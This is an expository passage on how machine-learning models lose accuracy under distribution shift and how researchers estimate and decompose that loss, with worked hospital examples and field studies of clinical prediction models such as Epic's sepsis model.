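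A user with a few labelled target sets could correct a constant bias like this, but a user without target labels wouldn't know about it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for drawing all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions become biased under shift. It adds evidence from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data. This could expose the classifier that relies on chest tubes, as long as the foundation model doesn't rely on them too.

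*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) points out that estimating a score to within α with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of log(1/δ) / α² fresh labelled cases, whatever the distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 300 randomly chosen labelled cases are enough to estimate an error rate to within 7.8 points with 95% confidence. ALSA, the most accurate of the methods tested on Office-31, was off by about that much on average. So a hospital that can get a few hundred diagnoses checked should do that first. It can then use a label-free method to watch for changes between checks, and compare the method's estimates with the labelled results to see whether its assumption holds at that hospital.

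## Statistical analyses that split the gap into causes

A deployed model usually receives its inputs long before anyone knows the right answers, so changes in the inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that engineers often monitor changes in the data instead of measuring error, even though these changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Error can stay the same after a large change in the data and rise sharply after a small one.

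### Tests that compare two samples of inputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting a shift from unlabelled images. Each test raises an alarm if the source and target samples differ by more than chance would explain if both came from the same distribution. Because an image has too many pixels to compare directly, the tester first reduces it to a few numbers. The best reduction overall was to run the images through a classifier trained on the source and keep its probabilities for the ten classes. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the source and target probabilities for each class, and the method raises an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. This method detected 19% of the simulated shifts with ten target images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000.

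Some of the alarms were correct but useless because the shift did not reduce accuracy. In COIL-100, a set of objects photographed from all sides, the source contained views from 0° to 175° and the target contained views from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. The tests also found a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose split researchers had treated as random for years. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this shift was also harmless.

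A tiny p-value mostly reflects a large sample. Suppose group B grows from 20% to 21% of patients, and the hospitals compare 100,000 patients each. The difference is 5.5 standard errors, so any test would detect it. But if the error is 5% in group A and 20% in group B, this shift raises the overall error by only 0.15 percentage points.

The tests also miss harmful changes that leave the inputs as they were, such as a new diagnostic rule.

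Rabanser and colleagues suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the target examples that a classifier most confidently classifies as target data, then testing the model on them. In their experiments, this took far fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. But it checks only the most unusual inputs, so it could miss a new diagnostic rule for ordinary-looking patients.

### Changes that cancel out

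Suppose a third hospital adopts the classifier from the earlier example. Group A makes up 90% of its patients, and the error is still 5% in group A but 35% in group B. The overall error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%

which is exactly the source error. The gap is zero although both the mix of patients and the error in group B have changed, and a patient in group B is now almost twice as likely to get a wrong diagnosis. The balance is also fragile. If group B returned to 20% of patients, the overall error would rise to 11%.

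*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called SHIFT. It first looks for subgroups for which a model's performance has fallen unacceptably, and then looks for the variables that explain the fall.

### Two orders, two answers

At the second hospital, the gap is 9.5 points. Two things changed there, the mix of patients and the error in group B, and one can calculate the overall error for each combination of old and new:

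| | Old errors (5% and 20%) | New errors (5% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (80% A, 20% B) | 8% | 10% |
| New mix (50% A, 50% B) | 12.5% | 17.5% |

The same data give two correct ways to split the rise from 8% to 17.5%, depending on which change is made first. If the mix changes first, it adds 4.5 points, and the change in errors then adds 5. If the errors change first, they add only 2 points, and the change in mix then adds 7.5.

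The answers differ because the two changes reinforce each other. The new mix alone adds 4.5 points and the new errors alone add 2. Another 3 points appear only when both changes happen, because the extra patients in group B also face the higher error. Each calculation attributes those 3 points to whichever change it applies second.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a cause's contribution over all orders in which the causes can be changed. Here it assigns (4.5 + 7.5) / 2 = 6 points to the mix and (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 points to the errors. This treats the two causes symmetrically, but splitting the 3 shared points in half is a convention that no further data could confirm.

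So anyone who claims that most of a gap is "due to" covariate shift needs to give the order or averaging rule they used. With the groups as the only input, the share due to covariate shift is 47%, 63% or 79%, depending on that choice. At the third hospital, the mix contributes −1.5 or −3 points and the errors +1.5 or +3, so the order changes the sizes of the contributions but not their signs. In a later example, the order changes the signs too.

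When deciding what to repair, it's often more useful to calculate how much each repair would reduce the error. If the second hospital could bring the error in group B back to 20%, its overall error would fall from 17.5% to 12.5%, a gain of 5 points. If it could restore the old mix instead, the gain would be 7.5 points. The two gains add up to 12.5 points, more than the whole gap, because both include the 3 shared points that either repair would remove. Neither gain equals the Shapley value of the cause it repairs.

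### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Splitting the gap is harder when the inputs are X-rays or census records instead of two groups. Changing the mix of inputs while keeping the old errors requires knowing how often the model would have been wrong on the new inputs under the old labels, which is impossible if the source contains no such inputs.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the labels only on inputs that both distributions contain. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the frequencies of an input in source and target, and r_S(x) and r_T(x) the model's error on cases with that input. The shared distribution is

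c(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

which is large only where both frequencies are. Writing E_c for an average over the shared distribution, they split the gap into three terms:

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = (E_c[r_S] − E_S[r_S]) + E_c[r_T − r_S] + (E_T[r_T] − E_c[r_T])

Each term is the change in error from one step. The first step replaces the source inputs with the shared ones and keeps the source relation between input and label. Its term is large if the target has more of the familiar inputs that the model already found hard. The second step keeps the shared inputs and switches to the target relation between input and label, so its term measures concept shift. The third step keeps the target relation and replaces the shared inputs with the target inputs. Its term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

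For the second hospital, the shared distribution has 68.3% of patients in group A and 31.7% in group B. The error on this distribution is 9.76% at the old error rates and 12.93% at the new ones. The three terms are 1.76, 3.17 and 4.57 points. The first and third come from the change in mix and total 6.33 points, and the second comes from the change in error rates. This is close to the Shapley split.

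The order problem remains, because using the source distribution as the shared one gives the errors-first split, while using the target distribution gives the mix-first split. Cai and colleagues choose a compromise between the two. They report that other reasonable choices led to much the same conclusions in practice, but acknowledge that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

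To estimate the terms from equally large samples, one proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let π(x) be its probability that an input comes from the target.
2. Give each source case the weight π(x) and each target case the weight 1 − π(x).
3. Calculate the weighted error of the source cases, which estimates E_c[r_S], and of the target cases, which estimates E_c[r_T].
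4. Subtract neighbouring numbers in the sequence: source error, the two weighted errors, target error.

A source patient who looks 90% likely to come from the target gets a weight of 0.9, and a target patient who looks the same gets 0.1. No weight exceeds 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can be very large, such as the 50 in the earlier example. A correction to the weights accounts for any difference in sample size. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives standard errors.

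### Case studies with census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues trained models on US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created some of the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find. They also applied it to the FMoW satellite images. The table gives each term in percentage points:

| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels given inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
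|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without data on education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 only, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The standard errors for the census shifts are at most about 1.3 points, and those for the satellite images at most 0.4.

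In the first case, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed most of the drop to concept shift. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it and retrained on data from West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

In the second case, the training data included no one over 25, and the analysis attributed nearly all of the performance loss to unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the third case, the training data included some older people, but too few, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

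The third case also shows that the largest term in the table does not always indicate the right remedy. Its largest term is still unfamiliar inputs, which would suggest collecting new data under the researchers' guide, but reweighting was enough. They chose reweighting because the first term was larger than in the second case.

On the satellite images, domain-adversarial training, which aligns the features of the two distributions, shrank both terms for a change in inputs. But the term for changed labels, called "concept shift", grew from about zero to 5.29 points, and the network did no better on the target than an ordinary one. The images and labels were the same for both networks, but Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to each network's internal features instead of the images, so concept shift here is a change in how the features relate to the labels. This is the practical version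 of the earlier counterexample in which aligning the inputs destroyed the joint model.

The method's developers state that it compares only two distributions at a time, works only for an average loss (so not for an F1 score or the error of the worst group), and fails if source and target share no inputs.

### When a variable is missing

The problem in the Maryland case is a general one. Suppose age explains the entire rise in group B's error. At both hospitals, the classifier errs on 15% of the group's younger patients and 40% of its older ones, but the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. The group's error then rises from 20% to 30%, as in the example. An analyst who has the patients' ages would attribute the whole 9.5-point gap to covariate shift. An analyst who has only the groups would attribute between 2 and 5 points to concept shift, although the relation between input and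 label has not changed among patients of the same age.

Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift therefore depends on which variables were recorded. Adding variables can also make the split impossible. If the inputs include enough detail to identify the hospital, such as a name in the corner of the X-ray, the classifier in step 1 can separate the two samples perfectly, and no shared inputs remain.

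The most extensive evidence on which kind of shift dominates comes from *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which examined 172 source-target pairs across eight tabular datasets. Changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind, whereas machine-learning research has concentrated on changes in P(X). Algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. Details such as the type of model and its settings affected performance more than the size or kind of shift a robust algorithm was designed to withstand.

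The result is a good reason to doubt covariate shift as a default assumption for tables of customer or patient data, and to doubt the label-free methods that rely on it. But the result depends on which columns those tables include. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequent changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both inputs and labels. Changes in P(X) are more common in image recognition, because people label the same picture consistently wherever it comes from. A hospital that finds a large concept shift should therefore look for a missing column before concluding that the disease or the diagnostic rule has changed.

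### Attribution with a causal graph

When the label causes the input, a split into P(X) and P(Y|X) can mislead even if every variable is available. For example, the pneumonia detector's error rises from 2.4% in summer to 4.4% in winter only because more patients have pneumonia. If the detector's flag is treated as the only input, changing the frequency of flags first adds 6.4 points, and changing P(Y|X) then removes 4.4. In the other order, changing P(Y|X) adds 1.8 points and changing the frequency of flags adds 0.2. The estimated effect of concept shift changes sign with the order, and its Shapley average of −1.3 points doesn't correspond to anything that happened in the clinic. Splitting by P(Y) and P(X|Y) correctly attributes all 2 points to the change in the frequency of pneumonia.

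Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a mathematical example of the same difficulty. A model predicts Y as φX, and its loss is the squared error. In one world X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The loss changes by the same amount in both:

(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

Since data alone generally can't reveal the direction of causation, they ask the user to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. The graph breaks the joint distribution into mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

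P(V₁, …, V_n) = Π P(V_i | direct causes of V_i)

The method then reweights labelled source cases to calculate the model's error under every combination of source and target mechanisms. A mechanism's share of the gap is its Shapley value, the average change in error when that mechanism switches from source to target. The shares add up to the gap. A mechanism that has not changed gets zero, and one whose change reduces error gets a negative share. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 combinations, so larger graphs require approximations.

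Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They removed older patients from the source data to create a known shift, and used only 250 cases from the target. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data then removed 36.6% of the drop in performance, more than retraining on the few target cases or on both datasets together.

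This supports the method in a case with a planted cause. The other assumptions, that the user knows the graph and that the data include every variable in it, are hard to check in practice. For the Camelyon17 tumour images, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the image causes the label, because pathologists assign labels by looking at images. They found that most of the loss came from the change in P(X). If they had assumed instead that the tumour causes the tissue's appearance, they would have started with different mechanisms.

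### Splitting by variable without a graph

A hospital that knows only that the inputs cause most of a gap doesn't know what to fix. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers a more detailed split that doesn't require a full causal graph. The user divides the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and other variables Z, such as diagnosis codes. The method changes P(W), then P(Z|W), then P(Y|W, Z), always in this order, and records how much each step adds to the error.

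It then asks how well a change in only some of the variables in Z would account for the second or third step. Let Δ be the change in error that the whole step causes among similar patients, and Δ_s the change when only the variables in a subset s shift. The value of the subset is

v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

which works like R², except that it explains variation in the change of error. Suppose a step raises the error by 10 points for half of the patients and lowers it by 10 for the rest. The average change is zero, so a method based on averages would have nothing to explain. If a shift in one diagnosis code alone would raise and lower the error by 5 points for the same patients, its value is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75. Shapley values then divide the credit among the variables.

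Feng and colleagues have to make assumptions about what a partial shift looks like. For the inputs, they assume that the chosen variables causally precede the others. For the labels, they assume that the new risk depends on the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen variables. These assumptions are weaker than a complete causal graph, but they can still be wrong. The results suggest where to investigate further. For instance, if a few diagnosis codes explain most of the gap, staff can check whether the patients really differ or the hospitals just record diagnoses differently.

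### How many target labels a split takes

All three methods need labelled cases from both the source and the target. The target sample can be too small to train a new model on, but it has to be large enough to measure each part of the gap, which is harder than measuring the whole gap.

Suppose the second hospital labels 1,000 patients, half in each group. In the mix-first order, the 5 points due to changed errors have a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points, even if the source errors are known exactly. With 100 labelled patients, the interval is about ±7 points, and the hospital couldn't tell whether the errors had changed.

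Estimating the other part of that split, the 4.5 points due to the mix, requires no target labels, because the calculation combines the old errors with the new mix. The result is the importance-weighting estimate of 12.5% from the previous section minus the source error of 8%. Drift tests also require no target labels, but they don't measure any part of the gap. Estimating anything that depends on how labels relate to inputs at the new hospital requires labels from there or some other knowledge of what changed.

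### Population change and faulty data together

Such knowledge can come from the software that prepares a model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, uses it to estimate error when the population has changed and some of the recorded data are also wrong. The main example is a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because users listen less, or because the program that matches users to their listening records fails, so the database shows zero activity for people who listen as much as before.

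Two existing methods each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded inputs have moved and that the labels stay with them. The experiment simulated each explanation in turn and then both, with matching failing for half of the users. The table shows how far the estimated F1 score was from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

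| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened, assuming no change was better than either method. The matching failure also looks like concept shift from the recorded data alone, because "zero activity" no longer means what it did before.

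The proposed method takes labelled data from an earlier period and recreates both changes on it. System logs record, for example, how often matching failed or how old the stored activity figures were, so the engineer can damage the old data in the same way. Importance weighting then adjusts for the change in population, using only variables that the fault didn't touch. Finally, the engineer runs the model on the altered data and scores it against the old labels, so the method needs no labels from the current period.

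On 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, this estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. But for loan defaults with missing values, it was off by 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

The method also estimates how much each repair would gain if the population and all other faults stayed as they are. The 5 and 7.5 points for the second hospital were calculated the same way. In a 12-week simulation with the streaming data, a matching failure in week 6 affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting the units of money, though an engineer who ignored the change in population would have judged it slightly harmful. By week 12, replacing stale activity figures with fresh ones would have lowered the F1 score.

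The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. The researchers simulated the faults in all of these experiments, and in the main tests they assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. Estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified.

### Many small changes with no single cause

The methods so far are used to find a few mechanisms that changed while the rest stayed fixed. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this "sparse" shift, and in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) they instead model a shift as the sum of many small random changes. Two hospitals may differ slightly in referrals, equipment, staff habits and many other respects, none of which explains much of the gap alone.

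Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) state the model formally in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*. The model divides all possible combinations of input and label into m regions that are equally likely under one distribution. It produces the other distribution by multiplying each region's probability by an independent random weight W with an average of 1, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because the regions involve both inputs and labels, P(X) and P(Y|X) both change.

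The model makes a simple prediction. For any quantity, such as age, blood pressure or the model's loss, the difference between the two sample averages is approximately normal, with variance

(1/n_S + 1/n_T + δ²) × variance of the quantity

where δ² is the variance of W divided by m. The first two terms are ordinary sampling error. The third is the strength of the shift, and it is the same for every quantity. One could therefore estimate δ from the inputs and use it to judge how large an error gap to expect.

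Suppose we estimate δ = 0.05 from the inputs at the second hospital, with 10,000 source patients and 1,000 target patients. The loss has a standard deviation of about 0.27 at 8% error, so a typical gap would be 0.06 × 0.27, or about 1.6 points. The actual gap of 9.5 points is almost six times as large. Many small random changes would not explain it well, so it would be worth looking for a specific cause. A gap of 2 points would be unremarkable, and splitting it in detail might only describe noise.

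Zhang and Rothenhäusler checked the prediction on five years of sales of 50 items in ten shops. They standardised the differences between one shop and each of the others and plotted them against a normal distribution. As the model predicts, the points fell roughly on a straight line that was steeper than sampling error alone would produce. The researchers also cite similar patterns in gene data and in replications of social-science studies. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies the model to such replications, where teams at different sites try to follow the same protocol but inevitably deviate from it in small ways.

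That setting suits the model unusually well because the teams are trying to avoid any systematic difference. By contrast, a new scanner or a change in the definition of sepsis does not resemble the sum of small accidental differences that the model assumes. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), which builds on the model, calls this assumption strong.

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) combines the two views by treating a shift as a systematic step followed by a random one. For example, a hospital might specialise in older patients and also differ from other hospitals in many small ways that favour no particular direction. The ratio of target to source frequency is then an ordinary covariate-shift weight multiplied by a random factor. If one of these two terms is always 1, the shift comes entirely from the other.

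## Observations of prediction models in use

Researchers can also test a finished model at a new hospital or on later patients by comparing its predictions with what happened. These studies can reveal problems that benchmark designers did not anticipate, such as late blood test results or doctors reacting to the model's alarms. However, many things change at once, and researchers cannot repeat the same period with only one of the changes to isolate its effect.

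### What AUROC measures

Most medical field studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score of sick > score of healthy) + ½ P(scores equal)

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if all of a model's predicted risks double. It also doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The earlier pneumonia detector, which flags 90% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones, has an AUROC of 0.94 in both summer and winter, although its error rises from 2.4% to 4.4%.

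AUROC can also change when the model is as good as before for every patient. Suppose it is 0.82 among a hospital's inpatients. The hospital then opens an emergency department, and people with sprained ankles double the number of patients without the disease. These new patients all score lower than any patient with the disease. Half of the comparisons between a patient with the disease and one without it are now certain to be correct, so AUROC rises to ½ × 0.82 + ½ × 1 = 0.91. AUROC will be lower at a hospital that treats mostly complicated cases.

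According to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, if a model ranks well but nobody has checked its calibration, staff can use it to decide whom to examine first, or to raise alarms at a threshold whose hit rate and false-alarm rate someone has measured on outside data. They can't assume that a predicted 0.3 means a 30% risk.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

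The two AUROCs differ in patients, labels and timing, and can't show how much each contributed to the difference of 13 to 20 points. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, so those scores partly reflected what the clinician already suspected.

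Later tests of the same model elsewhere gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

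Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, setting each alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

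| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Each of the four health systems had tuned the new version on its own past patients, so the new version was in effect four models. The first version, which kept running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. That spread is about as large as the shortfall reported in 2021.

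AUROC was highest at the hospital systems where sepsis was rarest and the typical visit lasted only a few hours. One would expect this, because patients with minor complaints such as sprained ankles are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest a further reason, that more of the sepsis cases at these systems had begun before the patient arrived, and such cases are easier to predict. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because so few of its patients had sepsis.

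A hospital can't rely on another hospital's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases.

The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. A test set built from complete records would probably not have revealed this problem.

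Epic has since cited this study in reply to a meta-analysis that found its tools' performance varied between sites. It told the reporter Vaidya that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models. That is a fair point about the first version's low scores, but scores still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after local tuning.

Performance doesn't always drop sharply at a new site. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a different sepsis model on more than 200,000 patients at four sites of a community health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

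### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, reports on a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. Its researchers trained a model on Asian datasets to identify high-risk pregnancies and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria:

| | Source data | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
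| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| High-risk women caught, at 20% false alarms | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

In Nigeria, the model's probabilities were off by about 23 percentage points, as measured by expected calibration error, which groups cases by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency. A clinic that acted on these probabilities would often be misled, even though an AUROC of 0.865 would look respectable in many papers. Simple recalibration helped, and logistic regression kept its performance better than more complex models.

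The choice of training data mattered as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public collection reached an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, and models trained on another reached 0.816. The researchers also removed 1,987 duplicate records, more than the 1,524 external records they used. If the duplicates had stayed in, the same woman could have appeared in both the training and the test data, which would have inflated the source score and the gap.

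Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, AUROC was only 0.581 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.73), and the model flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. Yesil presents this as the worst failure. The result is worrying but uncertain, and some decline in AUROC is normal in any group chosen by an important input, because its members differ less on that input. It would be fairer to compare this group with the same third of the source data.

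### Older models and later patients

To measure how much older training data worsens predictions, one can train models on data from different years and test them on the same patients. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained ten models, each on one year of admissions from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 for the oldest model and 0.878 for the newest, but the model trained on 2013 admissions did best, with 0.881.

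This design resembles the Target Drop, because the later patients are equally difficult for every model. A loss of under three points over nine years is small, but the result covers only the ranking, and the models may have differed more in calibration.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports on a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need a hospital bed, then run on patients from 2018 to 2023. AUROC rose from 0.860 to 0.875 and accuracy from 81.4% to 83.0%. But the average daily error in the predicted number of beds also rose, from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly because of the years 2020 to 2022.

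Small errors in the same direction add up when a hospital plans beds. If 200 patients arrive and the predicted probabilities are on average 4 points too high, the forecast is off by 8 beds, even if the ranking is perfect. (The 0.04 comes from the training data, where the average prediction usually matches the average outcome almost exactly, so some increase was to be expected.)

In other cases the data change clearly but the model still mostly works. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* studied intensive-care units in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 links between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between the earlier and later years, even after adjustment for other factors. A model fitted to one period still ranked patients well in another, though it predicted too many deaths. The changes had partly cancelled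 each other out. Correcting the baseline risk, a single number, would fix most of such an error, but an engineer who saw only the 15 changed links might have rebuilt the whole model.

*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* compared 152 later patients with the 928 original ones and found no significant change in the model's six inputs or in the frequency of the outcome. AUROC was still 0.88 in the later patients, but the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. Tests for changes in the inputs would not have revealed this problem, although with 152 patients they could also have missed a moderate shift.

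A change in disease frequency does not always fully explain a drop in a model's performance. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, a model's AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.586 while the share of infections that resisted all drugs fell from 76% to 38%. The paper describes this as pronounced label shift. But pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so either something else also changed or the original score was too high. With only 60 later cases, it is hard to tell which.

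Published prediction models usually perform worse on new data than on their developers' own. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, found AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.993 on the developers' own data and 0.577 to 0.869 on patients from other hospitals or later periods. The highest score, 0.993, came from a model that nobody had tested elsewhere. According to the review, scores were higher on outside data in only one small study of children, but its table also includes a model that scored 0.720 internally, 0.577 at one outside site and 0.798 at another. Only two of the 13 studies reported a calibration check.

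### Outcomes that nobody records

A bank learns whether a loan was repaid only if it granted the loan, and a hospital learns the result of a blood test only if a doctor ordered it. Researchers call these selective labels. The error measured on labelled cases can therefore differ from the error across all cases, even within the source distribution.

In the earlier hospital example, the error is 5% in group A (80% of patients) and 20% in group B. Suppose doctors order the test that reveals the true diagnosis for 10% of group A and 80% of group B. Of 1,000 patients, they test 80 in group A and 160 in group B. The error is 15% among the tested patients but 8% among all patients.

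Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine a correction for this with importance weighting. Let D be 1 if someone recorded the label and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability of a recorded label for a source patient with inputs x. Then

R_T(f) = E_S[ w(X) · D / π(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

where w(x) is the importance weight. Each tested patient in group A stands for 10 patients and each in group B for 1.25, which recovers the 8%. Multiplying these by the importance weights for the second hospital, 0.625 and 2.5, gives 12.5%, the same estimate as with complete labels, and still five points too low.

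Products of weights can be very large, so Ulichney and Coston train a second model to predict the classifier's loss from a patient's inputs, rather than using this formula directly. They average the second model's predictions over the unlabelled target patients, then add a weighted average of its errors on labelled source patients. The remaining bias depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the second model, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

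One study tested a method for estimating deployment error on records from US intensive-care units, using a model trained at one hospital and applied to three others with different patients. It simulated the outcomes so that the true error was known, and made labels scarcer for older patients, who were at higher risk. The method's estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals, although methods that corrected for only the difference in patients or only the missing labels sometimes had a similar typical error. With real blood tests, the methods often gave different estimates, and nobody could check which was right because the missing results don't exist.

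The method requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a recorded label, so a bank that never lends below a certain credit score can't use it. It also requires that, among patients with the same recorded inputs, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome. Ordering a test because a patient looks pale violates this requirement unless the paleness is recorded. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor like this, every method became biased.

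### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. In these cases the target distribution depends on the model, as with the lender whose applicants all started wearing Oxford shoes in response to its model.

Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 30 of the cases. The records then show 20 cases among 100 alarms, so the alarms seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. Preventing more cases would make the model look even less accurate, and a model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk that such patients face without treatment.

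The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alarm more likely to be counted as correct. Patients with untreated sepsis don't count as septic, so the model's failures to detect them aren't counted as errors.

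Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think this effect was small. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to earlier levels, and all four health systems had already used alarms from the first version. The comparison may still slightly favour the new version, because doctors saw only its alarms. Hiding both versions' alarms from doctors would have made the comparison fairer, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

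### Monitoring with true labels

A hospital using a model needs to notice harm early without frequent false alarms. Ordinary statistical tests aren't suited to this. If the hospital tests the model on a new batch of patients every week, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed.

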